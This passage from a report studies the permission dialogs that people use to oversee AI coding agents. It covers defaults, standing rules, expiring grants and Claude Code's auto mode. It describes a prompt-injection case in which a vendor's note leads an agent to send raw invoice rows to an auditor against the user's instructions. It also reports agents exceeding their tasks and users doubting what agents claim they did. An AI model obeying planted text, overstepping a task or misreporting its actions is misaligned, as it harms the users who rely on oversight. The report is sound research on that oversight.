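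Typing the option by hand resembles the retyping attractor, since the user has to spell out the word "dangerously". But terminals allow pasting, which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues disabled. A developer can also recall the last command with one key or save it under a two-letter alias, and after that, ignoring the warning takes no effort. In Claude Code's settings, the same mode has a milder name, "bypassPermissions".

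The user also reads the warning only once, before the agent has proposed anything, and then sees hardly any prompts for the rest of the session. When the user reads it, nobody can tell whether the agent will ask to list a folder or delete a database. A conspicuous prompt for a single broad request at least comes with a particular task and reason.

Nobody appears to have tested whether the alarming name changes behaviour. Many developers run agents without permission prompts, but even more might do so if the option sounded harmless. A company could test this by randomly showing new users either the current name or a neutral one and comparing how many turn the option on.

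### The price of friction

Attractors take time, and the most effective ones take the longest. In the 2014 experiment, people needed about 13 seconds to deal with the retyping dialog even after 20 rounds of practice. For a developer who sees 200 prompts a day, retyping in every prompt would take about 43 minutes a day, and swiping would take 13 minutes. If only two prompts a day required retyping, it would take less than half a minute. The first encounter takes longer, typically 57 seconds for retyping and 39 seconds for swiping, because people have to work out how to respond.

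People also dislike interruptions for reasons other than lost time. Bahr and Ford (2011), in *How and why pop-ups don't work*, report that responses to pop-ups range from mild irritation to vocal annoyance, though their two studies had only 12 participants each. *Making & Breaking Interface Habits* tested a dialog with 19 people in a laboratory and 18 on their own phones. People became faster and more accurate as the dialog grew familiar, and they lost those gains when the design disrupted the habit. So a dialog that keeps changing, like Villamarín Salomón's (2009) warnings with randomised options, can cause mistakes as well as prevent them.

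The more serious objection is that irritated users will switch the prompts off. A developer who tires of retyping "all repositories" can start the next session in bypass mode, where even a plainly dangerous command may run without approval. Some people similarly responded to cookie notices by installing software that blocks them. None of the attractor experiments could detect this reaction, because participants had no way to turn the dialogs off.

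If an attractor annoys enough users into switching to bypass mode, it can stop fewer bad requests overall than ordinary prompts do. Suppose that ordinary prompts stop 14% of bad requests, as in Anthropic's study, that a strong attractor raises this to 40% among people who keep their prompts on, and that bypass mode stops none. The attractor then stops more bad requests overall until 65% of users have switched, since 0.35 × 40% = 14%. If the attractor only raises the figure to 20%, the gain is gone once 30% of users switch. The 40% and 20% are invented, but they show that moderate annoyance is worth accepting for a large improvement but not for a small one. The harm would also fall unevenly, because those who switch lose the protection that ordinary prompts gave them.

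Designers can limit the annoyance by marking only the broadest requests and by having approvers swipe instead of retype where a mistake would be easier to undo. They can also let the agent continue with other parts of the job while a broad request waits for an answer, so that an approver can take a minute to think without stopping all the work.

There is even less evidence about long-term use. Every experiment on attractors described here lasted a single session, and the heaviest repetition lasted only a few minutes. Bravo-Lillo acknowledges that real habituation builds up over much longer periods. Showing many dialogs in a few minutes may exaggerate habituation compared with showing a special dialog twice a day, because attention partly recovers overnight. But months of use could also cause more habituation than any short experiment can show. Someone who has swiped across "all files" 200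 times may do it as automatically as clicking "allow".

Vance and colleagues ran a longer study, lasting three weeks, but it tested changing appearances rather than chores. Busse and colleagues think the rapid-fire design is suitable only for a first look at an idea, and they call for long studies on people's own devices.

For agents, such a study would randomly assign developers to plain or conspicuous dialogs for broad requests and follow them for several months. The researchers would occasionally plant a harmless imitation of a bad request, as Anthropic did, and record how many developers stopped it. They would also need to count how many legitimate requests developers refused and how many developers turned their prompts off. Without these counts, a dialog that merely drives people away would look like a success, as the ten-second delay did in 2012.

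## Showing what a grant would allow

An approver who stops to read a broad request can still misjudge it, as most people did with Android's permission lists. To judge it well, the approver needs to know what the user originally asked for, exactly what the grant would permit, and what the consequences would be.

Many permission prompts show only part of what a grant would allow. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and their users' files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command, such as "python3 setup.py", but not its effect on the files.

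The original instruction matters because an agent can stay within its permissions and still do something the user did not want. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that an agent given access to a whole workspace and asked to change one project had changed others too. Salerno and colleagues also want prompts to show whether the user could undo an action, since deleting an easily restored file is very different from permanently changing the system.

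### A narrow request that breaks the user's instructions

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the request itself looks harmless. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note containing a planted instruction and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor.

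This request is narrow. It covers one file and one recipient, the user has approved that recipient, and the task requires the agent to send the auditor something. A system that marks only broad requests would show an ordinary dialog, and a ban on broad requests would let the file through. A mark for "sends information" would appear, but the same mark would appear if the file held only the totals.

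The request is wrong because the user had earlier limited the auditor to totals and the agent had filled the file with rows. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation is visible in the request itself, for example when the recipient is someone the user has prohibited.

### The same request in four dialogs

To find out which information helps, Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, to approve or deny an agent's proposals. The proposals involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some came after as many as 12 steps of work. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on proposals that broke the user's instructions, which gave 960 decisions in total. Twenty people used each of four interfaces:

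- Conventional prompt: a short description of the action.
- Exact action: the description plus the details of the tool call, such as the file and the recipient.
- Chronological log: all of that plus the user's original instruction and a list of everything the agent had done, in order.
- Consequence view: the same facts as the log, arranged around the result of the pending action.

For the invoices, the consequence view opens with the user's instruction, word for word. Below it, the file's history appears next to a card that lists the tool, the file and the recipient. The statement "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" appears just above the buttons, followed by a sentence explaining that the agent would send the attachment to the approved auditor. The dialog highlights the two events behind the statement, which the reviewer can open. It does not label the request a violation, so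 the reviewer still has to compare the statement with the instruction.

The table shows the results that Hossain and colleagues report.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved (%) | Legitimate requests approved (%) | Comprehension (% correct) | Median decision time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0 | 91.7 | 57.1 | 16.3 |
| Exact action | 43.3 | 90.0 | 67.9 | 23.4 |
| Chronological log | 32.5 | 87.5 | 76.7 | 38.6 |
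| Consequence view | 24.2 | 85.8 | 81.7 | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the conventional prompt, and another 8.3 points lower with the consequence view.

People also got better at telling the two kinds of request apart. The odds ratio used to judge attractors (lower is better) fell from 0.11 with the conventional prompt to 0.05 with the consequence view.

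With the consequence view, approvers stopped about 31 more of every 100 unsafe requests than with the conventional prompt, but they also lost about 6 more of every 100 legitimate ones. If only 2.5% of requests were unsafe, approvers would lose about seven legitimate requests for each additional unsafe one they stopped, compared with about 30 for retyping.

The median decision took twice as long with the detailed dialog as with the conventional prompt. At 33 seconds each, 200 prompts a day would take nearly two hours, while two would take about a minute. So a system has to reserve the detailed dialog for a few requests, and breadth alone is a poor way to choose them. In the invoice example, the system would need the file's history to identify this request as one that deserved the longer dialog.

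### Rearranging the facts

The log and the consequence view contain identical facts, so comparing them shows the effect of organisation alone. Of 120 unsafe requests, people approved 39 with the log and 29 with the consequence view. After adjusting for the type of task, its length, the order of the trials and differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated a reduction of 7.9 percentage points. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true difference if their model is right, ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Rearranging the facts may have prevented many unsafe approvals, made no difference or caused a few.

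Such a wide range is unsurprising with only 20 users per interface, because a few unusually careful people could account for a gap of ten approvals. The estimated effect on legitimate requests was small (−1.7 points) but just as uncertain. There is somewhat better evidence that the consequence view saved time, about five seconds per decision compared with the log.

The consequence view made no difference for the violations that were hardest to trace, those that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests of this kind with either interface. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one statement is too compressed for such cases and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

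The study probably overstates how well all four interfaces would work in practice. Reviewing was the participants' only job, while a developer answers prompts in the middle of other work. Half of the proposals were unsafe, so participants had good reason to stay alert, and nobody used an interface long enough to tire of it. Even under these conditions, participants using the best interface approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe proposals.

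A clearer display can also mislead people. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate. In the invoice study, by contrast, participants' confidence matched their accuracy more closely with the consequence view than with the log.

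### Following a warning without understanding it

Google redesigned Chrome's certificate warning in 2014 to make it easier to understand. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes the goal as helping users know where the threat came from, which data was at risk and how likely a false alarm was. The team removed technical terms from the main text and lowered its reading level from about eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh. They also named examples of what an attacker might steal, such as passwords and credit cards.

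The researchers then compared the new text with four existing warnings, using 7,537 answers to short online surveys. One question asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email. With the new text, 49.2% of respondents correctly answered that a hacker might read the email, compared with 37.7% with Chrome's old text. The only other option was that the computer might get malware, so respondents who saw the new text did no better than if they had guessed.

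The new text did not help people understand which data was at risk. When the survey asked what a hacker could see if someone ignored the warning on a bank's website, 18% chose only bank statements, the same share as with the old text. Another 65% chose every item on the list, including documents on their own computer.

Behaviour changed much more. In a field experiment, users turned back at 30.9% of Chrome's old warnings. The new text raised this to only 32.1% in the old design, but to 58.3% in a new design that made the safe choice a bright blue button and put the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". After the release, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62%, and was still 61% several months later.

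Felt and colleagues had hoped users would understand the warnings, and regarded mere obedience as second best. Pushing people towards the safe choice works well if the designer knows which choice is safe, but with an agent's request the designer often doesn't. A user who refuses the "repo" token because "deny" is the bright button is protected from a malicious task, but may be unable to finish a legitimate one. The Chrome experiment had the same limitation, because the researchers could not tell which warnings concerned real attacks.

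They blame the poor comprehension partly on conflicting expert advice that a warning should be short and simple but also specific and complete. Permission prompts face the same conflict. "Read and change all your repositories" is easy to understand but omits the token's power over team memberships and webhooks, while a full list would be accurate but rarely read.

### Showing people their own photos

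A prompt can also make a permission concrete by showing what it would expose. Harbach (2014), in *On The Adoption of End-User IT Security Measures*, built a version of Android's installation page that displayed examples of the user's data. If an app wanted access to storage, the page showed the user's photos one after another and warned that the app could delete them. For other permissions, it showed the user's contacts, recent calls or a map of the phone's current location.

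Harbach and three colleagues tested the page with 36 people on their own phones and 332 people online. The online participants chose apps for an imaginary friend, whose invented photos and contacts appeared on the page. For each of six purposes, participants could pick one of two similar apps or neither. One app in each pair requested more permissions than the other.

The table shows how the online choices changed between the standard page and the page with examples, with Harbach's percentages rounded.

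| Purpose | Permissions requested by the two apps | Chose the app with fewer (%) | Chose the app with more (%) | Chose neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing money | 3 and 6 | 36 → 34 | 50 → 29 | 14 → 38 |
| Taking notes | 2 and 8 | 79 → 58 | 13 → 13 | 8 → 29 |
| Playing a game | 0 and 4 | 49 → 68 | 45 → 23 | 6 → 9 |
| Checking the weather | 2 and 4 | 76 → 71 | 18 → 15 | 6 → 14 |
| Editing photos | 3 and 9 | 20 → 28 | 71 → 49 | 9 → 23 |
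| Searching | 2 and 7 | 16 → 21 | 83 → 65 | 1 → 15 |

When shown the examples, people switched to the game that needed no permissions, as a designer would hope. The result for note-taking apps was less encouraging, since the app with two permissions lost 21 points and the one with eight lost none. There, the examples seem to have put people off installing anything, without helping them compare the two apps.

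Fear probably played a part. When participants rated how afraid the page had made them that their friend would lose personal data, 57 of the 175 who saw the examples chose the highest rating, compared with 13 of the 157 who saw the standard page. Very frightened participants also looked at the permissions for longer. Harbach concedes that some examples were drastic, since few apps would delete a user's photos, and that such examples may become less effective if the harm never happens. The dialog was also new to everyone who saw it, and neither experiment tested whether people could explain the permissions better afterwards.

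Showing personal data in a dialog does not always have this effect. Harbach cites an experiment in which Facebook's login dialog showed people the profile details that another website would receive. This version worked no better than the ordinary dialog. People had already given these details to Facebook, so seeing them may have been less of a shock.

For the "repo" token, a concrete prompt could name a few of the 50 repositories the agent could change, choosing ones unrelated to the task to show that the agent would get more access than it needs. Picking only the most alarming names would risk the same blanket refusals as with the note-taking apps.

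### When the agent explains itself

An agent can write a good reason for a bad request, so the approver can't rely on the reason alone. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how explanations affect people's judgement. They gave 308 participants difficult factual questions and prepared answers from an imaginary AI system. Some answers were wrong, and some came with an explanation, clickable sources or both.

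Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. An agent's explanations could mislead approvers in the same way, although approving an action is a different task from answering a question.

Phone users, on the other hand, may barely notice a reason. In *Approximate vs Precise*, Berke and Johnson (2026) showed 2,579 American Android users location requests from a wallpaper app, a local news app and a ride-hailing app. The requests were randomly assigned to contain no reason, an informative one, an empty one ("Your location is needed for app functionality") or one that mentioned advertising. Just after the last request, only 32% of users could identify the reason they had seen. The reasons had no detectable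 effect on what people granted, even among that 32%.

Earlier evidence, by contrast, suggested that giving reasons increases approval. Cao and colleagues saw fewer denials on phones when apps gave reasons, but they did not assign the reasons at random. Berke and Johnson also describe a 2014 experiment with 772 smartphone users in which reasons raised approval regardless of their content. The findings conflict on whether a reason changes the number of grants, and none shows that reasons help people distinguish good requests from bad ones.

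*When Android Apps Request Location with a Reason* (Smith and Jain, 2027) surveyed 323 Android developers about requiring apps to give a reason when they request location. Most supported the idea, but many worried that apps would give dishonest reasons and asked how the platform would check them.

Offering a choice between scopes seems to help more than giving a reason. In Berke and Johnson's experiment, people could share either their precise or their approximate location, with neither option preselected. Among those who shared their location, 91% chose precise for the ride-hailing app and 71% chose approximate for local news. Most people evidently understood the difference when they saw both options. An agent's prompt could offer "this repository" next to "all repositories", if the platform supports both. But 57% also gave some location access to the wallpaper app, which didn't need it,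 so offering a narrower option doesn't ensure that people will refuse an unnecessary request.

### A record the agent cannot write

Many users already doubt what agents tell them. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% of practitioners expressed doubt about the actions their agents claimed to be taking. Hossain and colleagues therefore leave the agent's own account out of the consequence view. Separate software records each tool call and its effects, and tracks which files the agent used to make which others. In simplified form, its rule for a new file is

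history(new file) ⊇ history(input 1) ∪ history(input 2) ∪ …

where ∪ combines the histories and ⊇ means "includes at least". If the agent read the invoice rows while making report.csv, the rows remain in the file's history even if the agent renames or copies it.

Because this rule is deliberately cautious, the prompt's wording can be ambiguous. A file of totals is also made from the invoice rows, so "built from raw invoice rows" could describe the file the user wanted. The software has to establish whether the agent copied the rows or only added them up, and the prompt has to show which.

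Hossain and colleagues tested the software on 120 prepared cases that broke the user's instructions and 120 that did not. It caught 107 of the violations, missed seven, returned "unknown" for six, and raised five false alarms. It caught 69 of the 80 cumulative violations when it had the user's instruction to compare against, but only 30 without it, and false alarms rose to 15. A general warning that an action is sensitive is therefore a poor substitute for the user's own words. When some events were missing from the record, the software caught 51 of the 80 cumulative violations.

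In the volunteer experiment, however, every statement about consequences was correct. In real use, the software would sometimes show a wrong statement, or miss a violation and show none, and the reviewer might trust the dialog anyway. Even an accurate statement may not protect the user if the agent then does something other than what the user approved.

Reviewers are allowed to open the evidence so they can catch mistaken summaries, but they do not always check the right thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents ran tests and inspected the results, yet never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Sometimes they misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, though their success at finding defects varied widely. Hossain and colleagues propose showing reviewers deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries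 to see how many notice.

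## Defaults, standing rules and grants that outlast the task

An approver who understands a request may still press a button that also decides later ones. A permission prompt in Amazon's Kiro offers "Allow once", "Deny once", "Create allow rule" and "Create deny rule". In an example from Giri and Raina, the agent asks to print a file that holds the user's Amazon cloud credentials. "Allow once" applies only to that request, while an allow rule also allows later requests of the same kind. The dialog's layout can influence which button people press.

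### Why people keep what is preselected

A default is the option that takes effect unless the person changes it, and people tend to keep it. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an experiment on organ donation in which 82% of participants chose to donate when donating was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when there was no default and everyone had to choose.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons of how defaults affect choices, covering 73,675 people. In yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who took it by 27 percentage points on average. Across all 58 comparisons, the average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, but the results varied widely. Defaults had the expected effect in 46, no clear effect in ten and the opposite effect in two.

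Researchers have proposed three causes:

- Effort: keeping the default takes less work than changing it.
- Implied advice: people assume that whoever designed the choice recommends the default.
- Reference point: people treat the default as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss.

Jachimowicz and colleagues had two coders rate how strongly each study's design involved each cause. Defaults had larger effects when the design implied that they were recommended or made them look like the status quo. The effort of switching made no detectable difference, but few of the studies varied it. Outside the laboratory, that effort can vary greatly. Chile, for example, replaced a tick box for opting out of organ donation with a notarised statement.

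The true average may be smaller, because journals prefer to publish experiments that worked. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed a large collection of studies on nudges, small changes to how a choice is presented. After correcting for selective publication, it found no evidence that nudges work on average. For changes to the structure of a choice, the group that includes defaults, the estimated effect fell from 0.58 to 0.12 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. The paper did not analyse defaults separately. Jachimowicz and colleagues had checked their own collection for publication bias and found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing.

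Defaults also seem to matter most when people are in a hurry. *The Limits of Defaults* found in experiments that short decision times increased the default's advantage, which was trivial or absent when people had longer to decide. A developer who answers a prompt in a second or two is therefore more likely to choose the default button than someone who has to stop and read.

### Ticked boxes and missing buttons

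Cookie banners resemble permission prompts because they interrupt people who are trying to do something else. *(Un)informed Consent* reports an experiment that varied the banner on a German-language shopping website. One version listed several categories of cookies with every box already ticked, and another left the optional boxes empty. Among visitors who either accepted or declined everything, 83.55% accepted when the boxes were ticked and 0.16% when they were empty. Records from a company that supplies banners to about 2,000 other websites showed a similar gap, with acceptance rates of 98.84% and 5.59%.

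These percentages exaggerate the effect of the ticks alone, because visitors who saw empty boxes also had to click several times to accept everything. Many visitors ignored the banner. Of everyone who saw ticked boxes, only about 30% of mobile users and 10% of desktop users accepted all the cookies.

Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021), in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, found a case where preselection barely mattered. They asked 228 people in the United Kingdom to review the look of eight news websites, each with a different combination of three design tricks in its cookie banner. Some banners preselected "Agree", some coloured the "Agree" button blue, and some hid "Do Not Agree" behind a "Manage options" button. People agreed in 93.8% of cases, whatever the design. Agreeing brought them no benefit, and in 40% of cases they said they had not read any of the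 text.

The researchers then reversed the tricks to favour refusal and tested them on 255 other people. Preselecting "Do Not Agree" doubled the odds of refusal, and hiding "Agree" behind the extra button multiplied them by about two and a half. Colour again made no notable difference. Agreement fell to 53.2%, but some of the refusals were probably as thoughtless as the approvals had been. Participants misremembered 15.3% of their choices, compared with 2.6% in the first experiment.

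Other studies have also found large effects from taking a button off the first screen. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), removing "reject all" from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. In *Designing Consent* (2025), Farronato, Fradkin and Lin tested the same change during everyday browsing. They gave 563 Americans a browser extension that showed randomly chosen banners, first on 20 assigned websites and then, for a week, on sites the participants visited on their own. The extension passed each choice on to the website when it could, so the decisions had real consequences.

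When every option was visible and none stood out, people accepted all cookies on 65% of the assigned sites and 61% of the others. Hiding the "reject" button cut rejections by 17.8 percentage points on the assigned sites and 9.4 on the others. Hiding the "accept" button cut acceptance by 46 points on the assigned sites and 43 on the others. Changing the order or colour of the buttons moved acceptance by less than four points.

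### When the highlighted button is "always allow"

An "always allow" button is prominent and grants wider permission. Machuletz and Böhme (2019), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, tested a similar combination on 150 students using a flight-search website. The site's cookie dialog listed each purpose with an empty checkbox. Some students saw a grey button that confirmed their selection and a bright yellow one labelled "Select all and confirm". A control group saw no yellow button.

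The yellow button shifted the shares of people accepting everything or nothing by about 20 percentage points. Students who saw it were also worse at recalling what they had accepted, and they regretted their choice more after the researchers reminded them of it. About a third of those who pressed it had first ticked at least one box, so they may have thought they were confirming their own selection. The yellow button probably had more influence than Graßl and colleagues' blue one because it both stood out and saved work.

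Users already approve about 97% of permission prompts from coding agents, so the layout of a prompt can do little to raise approval. It can do far more to change how long an approval lasts. Someone who has decided to approve, and is thinking about the code, may barely care whether the button is labelled "once" or "always". All three proposed causes of the default effect then favour a highlighted "always allow", because it is the easiest button to press, looks like the company's recommendation, and appears to be the normal way to continue.

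Even a neutral layout gives people a reason to choose "always", because that choice saves them from answering later prompts. It also needs to happen only once. Suppose a developer chooses "always allow" at one in every 100 prompts about Python commands. The chance of having made the lasting grant after 50 prompts is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

If highlighting the button raises the rate to two in 100, the chance becomes 64%. These rates are invented, and the calculation treats each prompt as an independent decision. But a slight push at each prompt can add up, because the user keeps being asked until they choose "always".

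The cookie experiments suggest making "allow once" the prominent option and moving lasting rules to a second screen. That screen could state what the rule would cover and mark a rule such as "allow python" as broad. Closing the dialog should not grant the request. Farronato and colleagues found that 52.2% of participants believed that closing a cookie banner rejected the cookies, although most American websites treat it as acceptance.

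An extra screen could also backfire. When Farronato and colleagues hid the "accept" button, many people closed the banner without choosing anything. If work has stopped, a developer can't ignore an agent's request as easily and may switch to bypass mode instead. None of these experiments tested an agent's "always allow" button.

### How many users have granted lasting access

Lasting grants are common among people who use Claude Code from the command line, according to Anthropic's figures. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users had manually written an allow-rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

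Many of these rules set almost no limit. Anthropic reports that 5% of users "allow any shell command outright" and another 43% have rules as broad as "allow python", but does not specify whether the percentages cover all active users or only those who wrote a rule. If they cover all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule has one that permits practically anything. If they cover only rule-writers, about 24% of active users have such a rule.

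Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. The comparable share for Kiro's command-line version was 13.4%.

The 62% includes anyone who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command, so it does not mean that most users work without protection. Heavy users appear many times in the session figures. Some bypass sessions may have run inside isolated containers, as Anthropic recommends.

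Still, standing rules limit what a better dialog can do. Once a user has allowed all Python commands, the agent no longer has to ask before running one, so the dialog that creates the rule may be the last chance to warn the user.

An old rule can also take effect again after being suspended. Claude Code's auto mode, in which software reviews the agent's actions, suspends allow-rules that let the agent run arbitrary code. But the rules stay in the user's settings file and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. The user may have forgotten them by then.

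Standing rules can protect users too. According to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, a rule that denies a tool still blocks it in bypass mode, and a tool with an explicit "ask" rule still triggers a prompt. Someone who wants few interruptions can therefore keep a check on any tool that could do serious damage.

### When users write the rules in advance

If hurried clicks produce bad rules, people might do better by setting rules calmly before the agent starts. Ting Yan tested this in August 2026 for *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day, which covered an inbox, a trip to the airport and evening tidying up.

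The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went further than anyone had asked:

- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 of travel insurance
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
- posting publicly that the user was travelling
- buying a $25 pass to an airport lounge
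- reading private messages

Participants worked under one of three designs. In the first, they approved or denied every action. In the second, a model let eight necessary actions run and passed the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the participant. In the third, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of Yan's four categories (spending, sending, deleting and private information). Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

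The table compares the designs, using Yan's results. The share of excessive actions blocked under participants' own rules is calculated from the published counts.

| Measure | Approve every action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excessive actions blocked (%) | 59.6 | 53.9 | 39.6 |
| Excessive actions approved when asked (%) | 40.3 | 46.1 | 66.8 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
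| Average time, including writing rules (seconds) | 142.1 | 120.0 | 128.8 |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest excessive actions. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1 points). The 14.5-point difference from model review was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time over such a short session.

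The rules gave little protection because most of them postponed the decision. Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and ten to "allow". Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. No option was preselected, so a default cannot explain the result.

"Ask" was often a sensible choice, because a rule against all spending would have blocked the airport ride and a rule allowing it would have let the assistant buy the lounge pass. But 23 of 35 participants also chose "ask" for access to private information, where "never" would have blocked nothing the task required, since both actions involving such information went beyond the task. Participants could not have known in advance that the assistant would have no legitimate need for it.

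Participants approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions (66.8%) that the assistant asked about under "ask" rules. "Allow" rules let through only another 15. In 56 cases, participants had said before the simulated day began that the assistant should never do something similar, but then wrote an "ask" rule that covered the action. They approved 24 of those 56 actions.

The 66.8% and 40.3% figures cover different people and actions, so the gap between them does not show that writing rules makes people more lenient. Everyone who approved actions individually had to decide on all seven excessive ones. People who wrote rules and chose "never" for private information saw no prompt about reading messages, so those most likely to refuse were missing from the count.

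A fairer comparison includes the actions that rules decided automatically. Of the 245 excessive actions proposed to people with their own rules, 148 (60.4%) went ahead. That is still 20 points above the 40.3% for people who reviewed every action themselves, so leaving out the automatic refusals explains only part of the original gap.

Assignment was not fully random either. Yan first assigned people to the designs at random, but later recruited more participants for the rules group alone. Among people recruited before that change, those with their own rules blocked 25.0 points less than those who approved every action. The estimate is imprecise (9.8 to 40.2 points) because only 16 of the people recruited before the change were in the rules group, but the later recruitment does not seem to have caused the difference.

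The designs also differed in when people decided, how many prompts they saw and whether they had to set up rules. People may have relaxed because they thought their rules had already dealt with the danger, but the experiment cannot rule out other explanations. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so that feeling was a poor measure of how much they blocked.

Nothing real was at stake and the session lasted only about 11 minutes, so the study shows how people handled a first encounter with these rules. They might write different ones after weeks of use.

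Claude Code's users seem to behave very differently from Yan's participants. About half of them have written an allow-rule, while Yan's participants chose "allow" for only ten of 140 rules. The two groups differ in expertise, in what they ask agents to do, and in when they write their rules. Yan's participants chose before seeing any prompts, while a developer can write a rule after dozens of interruptions, mainly to make them stop.

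Yan suggests showing users examples of the actions that an "ask" rule would send to them for approval. The software could also propose narrower rules based on repeated decisions, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient while still asking about new ones. Before a reversible action, a short countdown could give users a chance to cancel. The study did not test any of these ideas.

### Grants that end by themselves

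A lasting grant works like a default for every later task. The agent keeps its access unless the user remembers the grant, finds the setting and revokes the access. With a time limit, access ends unless someone renews it.

The shortest grant is a one-time permission. Since Android 11, released in 2020, users have been able to give an app access to their location, camera or microphone "only this time". Some phone users in Cao and colleagues' study wanted such grants, but their preference does not show how much harm the grants prevent.

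One-time permissions also bring back the prompts that drive people to lasting rules. In the cookie experiment by Farronato and colleagues, people spent an average of 7.34 seconds on a neutral banner during ordinary browsing, and 62.4% preferred a single setting for the whole browser to separate choices on each website. In the researchers' model, such a setting was worth $3.70 more per person per week than the best site-by-site banner, mostly because it saved time.

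An agent can avoid much of this burden by requesting shorter grants for broader access. Permission to read one repository's issues can last for months without much danger, while the "repo" token could expire when the task that required it ends. If only two tasks a day need broad access, the user sees two extra dialogs a day.

Android 11 also introduced a feature that withdraws sensitive permissions from apps the user has not opened for a few months. The user does not have to remember granting them, and an app that nobody opens has little need for access. GitHub applies a similar rule to tokens, but only after a year without use.

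Removing unused grants does little about a "repo" token that the agent uses every week just to summarise issues. Software could instead record which operations the agent performs and withdraw permission for any it has not performed for a month. The "repo" scope cannot be split this way, so the user would have to replace the token with a fine-grained one.

Reminders leave the decision with the user. An iPhone sometimes shows a notice that an app has been using the owner's location in the background, with a choice of whether to keep allowing it. Many people would probably find something to change, since Bonné and colleagues' participants were uncomfortable with some of the access their apps already had. But a reminder is one more dialog for users to get used to, and if the grant continues when they ignore it, access is still the default.

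A fixed expiry date protects even users who ignore every message. Suppose an agent reads 100 emails, web pages and other outside texts a day, and one in 10,000 contains a malicious instruction. If *n* is the number of texts the agent reads while it holds the grant, the chance that it meets at least one such instruction is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*

This comes to about 1% for a grant that lasts one day, 59% for 90 days and 97% for a year. The rates are invented, and an agent that meets a malicious instruction may not follow it. The calculation also assumes that the texts are equally risky and independent of each other. Even so, it shows how a small daily risk can add up to a large one if nobody removes the grant.

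It is usually best for a grant to expire when the task ends. A daily limit could interrupt an overnight job, yet leave the agent with hours of unnecessary access after a ten-minute one. For long jobs, the agent could ask for renewal before a time limit runs out and, while it waits, continue with work that doesn't need the broad access.

If the renewal dialog highlights a "renew everything" button, people may extend the "repo" token as readily as they first approved it. The dialog could instead preselect only the operations and repositories the agent has used since the last approval, and require a separate choice for the rest. Past use is imperfect evidence of need, because an agent that has been choosing overly powerful tools will appear to need them.

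Expiry offers no protection while the grant is still active. A token that expired an hour after the reported GitHub attack would not have prevented the leak or made the published code private again.

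## When to refuse outright or let software decide

Better dialogs and expiry dates still leave the first decision to a person, and people approve most requests. A company can instead let software judge each request, or refuse some requests even if the user would approve them.

Automated review is already common. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for Claude Code's individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic says interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor now start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen another mode. Amazon announced a similar reviewer for Kiro in November.

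### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's guide to permission modes describes a fixed order of steps for each tool call. The first step that applies decides what happens.

1. Claude Code checks the user's own rules. A "deny" rule blocks the call, an "ask" rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow "allow" rule usually lets the call run. Auto mode ignores rules as broad as "allow python".
2. If no rule applies, the agent may read files and edit those in its project folder. Edits to a few protected files, such as Claude Code's own configuration, still need review. The agent's first attempt to read something outside the folder brings up a prompt.
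3. Everything else, including most shell commands and network requests, goes to the automated reviewer.
4. If the reviewer blocks the call, the agent learns of the block and looks for another way to do the job.

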